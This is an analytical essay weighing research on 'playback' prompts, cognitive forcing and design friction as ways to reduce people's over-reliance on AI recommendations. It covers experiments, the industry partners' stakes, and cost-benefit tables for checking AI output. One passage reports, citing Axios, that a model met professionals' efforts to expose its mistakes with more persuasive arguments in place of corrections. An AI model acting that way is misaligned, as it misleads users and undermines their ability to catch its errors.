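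The missing numbers matter because a fall in reliance can be good or bad. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without playback, employees follow 95 and reject 5 that are wrong, so they make 85 correct decisions. With playback, they follow only 85. They then make 95 correct decisions if the ten extra recommendations they reject are all wrong, but only 75 if those ten are all right.

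The reported gain in accuracy suggests the bank's results were closer to the good case. But going from 85 correct decisions to 86 would also be a gain, and few managers would add a step to every decision for that. We would also need to know how often the AI was wrong. If the researchers planted many bad recommendations, a prompt that makes people more suspicious would look more useful than it would be with a tool that is nearly always right.

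The claim about time is similarly hard to judge without knowing the task. Typing a short reason might take twenty seconds, which hardly matters in an hour-long credit review. For an employee who makes 90 quick decisions a day, it would add up to half an hour. That employee is also more likely to paste in the same reason every time, and the prompt would then take less time because the employee was no longer thinking of a reason for each decision.

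### The partners' part in the research

Accenture developed the tool used in the experiment and employed the participants. Four of the seven co-authors also worked there, according to the contributor notes McLaughlin reproduces in *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*. One was Paul Daugherty, then the firm's chief technology and innovation officer. Chakraborty gives the number of participants in a Fortune commentary, which the magazine labels as coming from Accenture, a sponsor of several Fortune products. Accenture advises other companies on AI, so it benefits from evidence that a modest change to the interface can make AI tools safer without making them slow.

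Commonwealth Bank also helped run the research on its own workplace. When Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced its collaboration with MIT that July, it said its Behavioural Science team would lead the projects, working with Gosline and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson. One project was to study how to avoid both over- and under-reliance on AI. The bank hoped the collaboration would "further strengthen its AI advocacy".

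Commonwealth Bank is a member organisation of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Engin Aygun, an executive manager for human-centred AI at the bank, spoke by video at the conference where Gosline presented her results. The initiative lists Accenture as a partner in the bank's work too, so the two sets of experiments are not fully independent.

These partnerships let Gosline study experienced employees, whom academics often have trouble recruiting. But Commonwealth Bank has invested heavily in AI and has reason to welcome a check that takes almost no time. Its *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) reports that the Compass AI assistant has answered more than 500,000 questions from the bank's business bankers, over three times faster than traditional methods. A slow check would use up some of that gain. Outsiders could judge whether playback avoids this if the partners released anonymised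 decisions and times for the people who saw the prompt and those who did not.

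## How designers and interface researchers have responded

Published criticism that names Gosline is scarce, and most writers who mention her agree with her. Wladawsky-Berger, for example, recounts her 2024 keynote with approval. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tested much the same idea, usually under other names such as "cognitive forcing" or "productive friction". Their experiments are the best independent evidence on whether adding friction reduces over-reliance.

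### Four kinds of friction instead of two

The most developed response that cites her comes from marketing. In *"Good" and "bad" frictions in customer experience*, Padigar, Li and Manjunath (2024) cite Gosline for the view that human involvement can improve decisions when AI guides a customer's purchase. But they replace her two kinds of friction with four. They define friction as the effort a customer needs to complete a task, and classify it by whether the customer wants to do the task and whether it has value for the customer's goal.

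Padigar and colleagues classify friction by whether people want the effort and whether it is valuable. Retyping an address is neither, so they call it "frustrating" friction and say companies should minimise it. Reading a loan's repayment terms is unwanted but valuable, so they call that effort "constructive". Effort that people enjoy is "rewarding" or "preference-based", depending on how much it helps them. Padigar and colleagues analysed 66 company announcements about frictionless service from 2016 to 2020 and found that firms were removing unpleasant tasks without regard to whether those tasks were valuable.

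Checking an AI's answer would usually count as constructive friction. This label is more precise than "good friction" because it allows for people disliking a step that helps them. But it doesn't help a designer identify which steps help, and a check that never finds anything only frustrates people.

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, makes a similar case without mentioning Gosline. In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, he points out that towns put speed bumps on some residential streets but not on highways, and that nobody wants one every five yards. He sees the hard part as working out how, when and in what form to add friction.

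### Does friction reduce over-reliance?

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users reason about a problem before they can take the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes doctors stop before they settle on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

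Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. For the step of picking out the ingredient, the results were:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
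| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance. But people with no AI got 49% of the same difficult meals right, so the steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

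The forcing steps also didn't significantly improve accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and on about 67% with a forcing step. With a forcing step, people seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

The 30-second wait tests almost nothing except the effect of slowing users down, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other two forcing steps. This weakly supports Gosline's view that a pause can help by itself, though each step had too few users for a precise comparison.

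A more recent experiment asked people questions after the AI had done some work, which is closer to playback. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

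People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question at all. The result shows that the wording of a prompt matters and that users are poor judges of which wording works, since they rated the what-if question as more helpful.

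Friction can also have no visible effect. In one experiment, 38 software-engineering students had 25 minutes to work on Python tasks with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Half used a version that made them type out its suggestions by hand, marked code pasted from the AI, and commented on their work line by line. The two groups did not differ significantly in mental effort, frustration, confidence, tasks completed or whether their code compiled. Many students never noticed the marks or ignored them. With 19 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not directly measure whether students accepted wrong code.

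Gosline could fairly answer that she recommends friction at chosen points, whereas these experiments applied the same steps whether the AI was right or wrong. If Buçinca and colleagues had added a forcing step only to the meals the AI got wrong, they might have kept the gain without the loss. A real product would need some signal of when the AI is likely to be wrong, and would have to get people to act on it. In the same experiment, people who saw a message when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

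### Who should go first?

Several forcing functions make people think before they see the AI's answer, which should limit anchoring. Gosline also advised people who rely on chatbots for opinions or company to form their own view first. However, her 2026 findings, as reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, often favoured putting the AI's input first.

Both positions can be right. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner has no correct answer to copy, and may want most of all to know what they think. A bank employee checking whether a customer is eligible for a product needs the right answer, and a good first draft may help.

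In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise called Engage-to-Unlock. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group had an ordinary chatbot throughout. The Engage-to-Unlock group started with a chatbot that guided them without writing the text, and could switch to the ordinary one once they had written down a position and an argument for it. A third group had the same two chatbots, but the second unlocked after a waiting time copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group. A fourth group had no AI.

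Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes |
| Time judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Total time | 45.5 minutes | 45.4 minutes |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% |
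| Flaws both found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

People who had to think first spent almost five minutes longer on the essay and almost five minutes less on the passages. They were not significantly better at judging the passages, and the difference in the last row was not significant either. Once they had found a flaw, they were better at saying what kind it was. The likely explanation is that they knew the sources better by then, which helped them work faster but did not make them much more vigilant.

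The group with the timed unlock copied about as little AI text as the Engage-to-Unlock group, so people may have copied less simply because they had less access to a chatbot that would write for them. But the timed group spent almost three minutes longer on the passages. This suggests that the thinking added something beyond the delay, although a software fault kept 14 of the timed group's 94 people from getting their unlock.

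Su and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when the AI goes first, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Gosline's. They also cite an experiment by Zhi and others in which early access to AI helped people who were short of time but could harm the critical thinking of people who had enough time.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also carries a risk. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Someone who has already written down a wrong answer may then defend it. An employer could reasonably ask trainees to answer first, because they need to learn the work, and let experienced staff start from an AI draft.

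### Is checking worth the cost?

The Nielsen Norman Group, a user-experience consultancy, argues in *AI Chatbots Discourage Error Checking* that users are "efficient (not lazy)" and will skip a check if the effort seems out of proportion to the chance that the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people decide strategically when to engage with an AI's explanation. On this view, people often over-rely on AI because of the effort checking takes, which designers can change.

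A check pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an analyst uses AI to write summaries for clients. A five-minute check costs $5 of the analyst's time and catches half of all errors. An error that reaches a client costs the firm $200. These figures and the variations in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Error rate | Chance of catching it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth it? |
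|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 50% | $200 | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| Better model | 2% | 50% | $200 | $2 | $5 | No |
| Better model, subtler errors | 2% | 25% | $200 | $1 | $5 | No |
| Better model, doubtful passages marked | 2% | 50% | $200 | $2 | $1 | Yes |
| Better model, higher stakes | 2% | 50% | $10,000 | $100 | $5 | Yes |

At the original cost per check and loss per error, checking loses money once the error rate falls below 5%. A firm that still required it for 1,000 summaries at a 2% error rate would spend $5,000 to avoid $2,000 in losses. The case for checking everything therefore weakens as models improve, and a step that was beneficial friction may be a waste of time a year later.

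The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein, who calls these systems "plausibility engines", is not reassured by the drop in hallucinations. Asking the chatbot to check itself takes little effort but can make matters worse. According to Axios, when Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in AI output, the model responded with more persuasive arguments instead of corrections. Errors that are harder to catch weaken the case for a quick look, but they may strengthen the case for a different kind of check, such as comparing each figure with the original accounts.

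One good answer Gosline has to the objection that checking takes too much effort is to make it easier. In a review of research on reliance, Microsoft (2024) reports that explanations designed for verification, expressions of uncertainty and AI self-critiques can reduce over-reliance by making checking easier. It also suggests highlighting low-confidence text, much as the Accenture tool did.

The other answer is to put checks where errors would be serious. A bank could let staff send routine meeting notes unchecked but still require a second look at every large loan, however good its model becomes.

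The calculation also supports her preference for changing the system over advising individuals. The analyst spends time on the check, while the firm and its client bear most of the loss if it is skipped. Skipping it can therefore make sense for the analyst even when it leaves the group worse off overall.

Users also have to guess the error rate. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, more than a third of people would see no errors in their first 50 uses and might stop checking. A company that tracks errors across thousands of uses can estimate the rate much better than any one employee, and can decide which checks are worth requiring.

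### Will people tolerate friction and keep noticing it?

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people likewise gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses between prompts by asking users which they like may therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

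Design friction can place a large burden on users. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and with no AI. One awkward version required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. A second showed its answer only while the user held down four keys, and a third replied only with questions.

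All six raised workload and frustration, and on average took longer than writing without AI. But people felt the work was more their own, and with the version that only asked questions, they later remembered about twice as much of what they had written. That might justify the extra time in a classroom, but most office managers would rather turn it off, because the tool is meant to save time.

Some participants also got around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back into the prompt. With playback, an employee could similarly paste in the AI's explanation. The least frustrating of the six versions asked users to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. People seem to mind extra work less when it contributes to the task.

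Reactions to friction also vary from person to person. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool that hid every second word of its ideas, revealed them slowly, or presented them as cryptic metaphors. Some enjoyed this and used the fragments to develop their own ideas. One, who had copied the AI's output word for word in the normal version, found every kind of friction annoying. Kocaballi and colleagues call this difference "friction disposition", and suggest that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

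Six people are too few to establish that, but Buçinca and colleagues found something similar in a larger group. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend letting users turn friction off. This would reduce resentment, but if they are right about who resists friction, the first to turn it off would be people who should keep it on.

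None of these experiments can show whether people keep noticing friction over time, because their sessions lasted about an hour or less. One of the six designers gave up on the final version. Kocaballi and colleagues call this "friction fatigue", which is different from gradually ceasing to notice friction over months. Everyone also used the versions in the same order, so the designer may have given up because the last version was the hardest.

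Gosline's answer to habituation is to keep changing the friction points, but another option is to use fewer of them. If an AI makes 100 recommendations a day and 2 are wrong, a prompt on every one interrupts people unnecessarily 98 times. If the system could pick out 10 doubtful cases that included both errors, one prompt in five would flag a real error. A company could test either approach by planting a few harmless errors each month and recording whether staff still caught them after a year.
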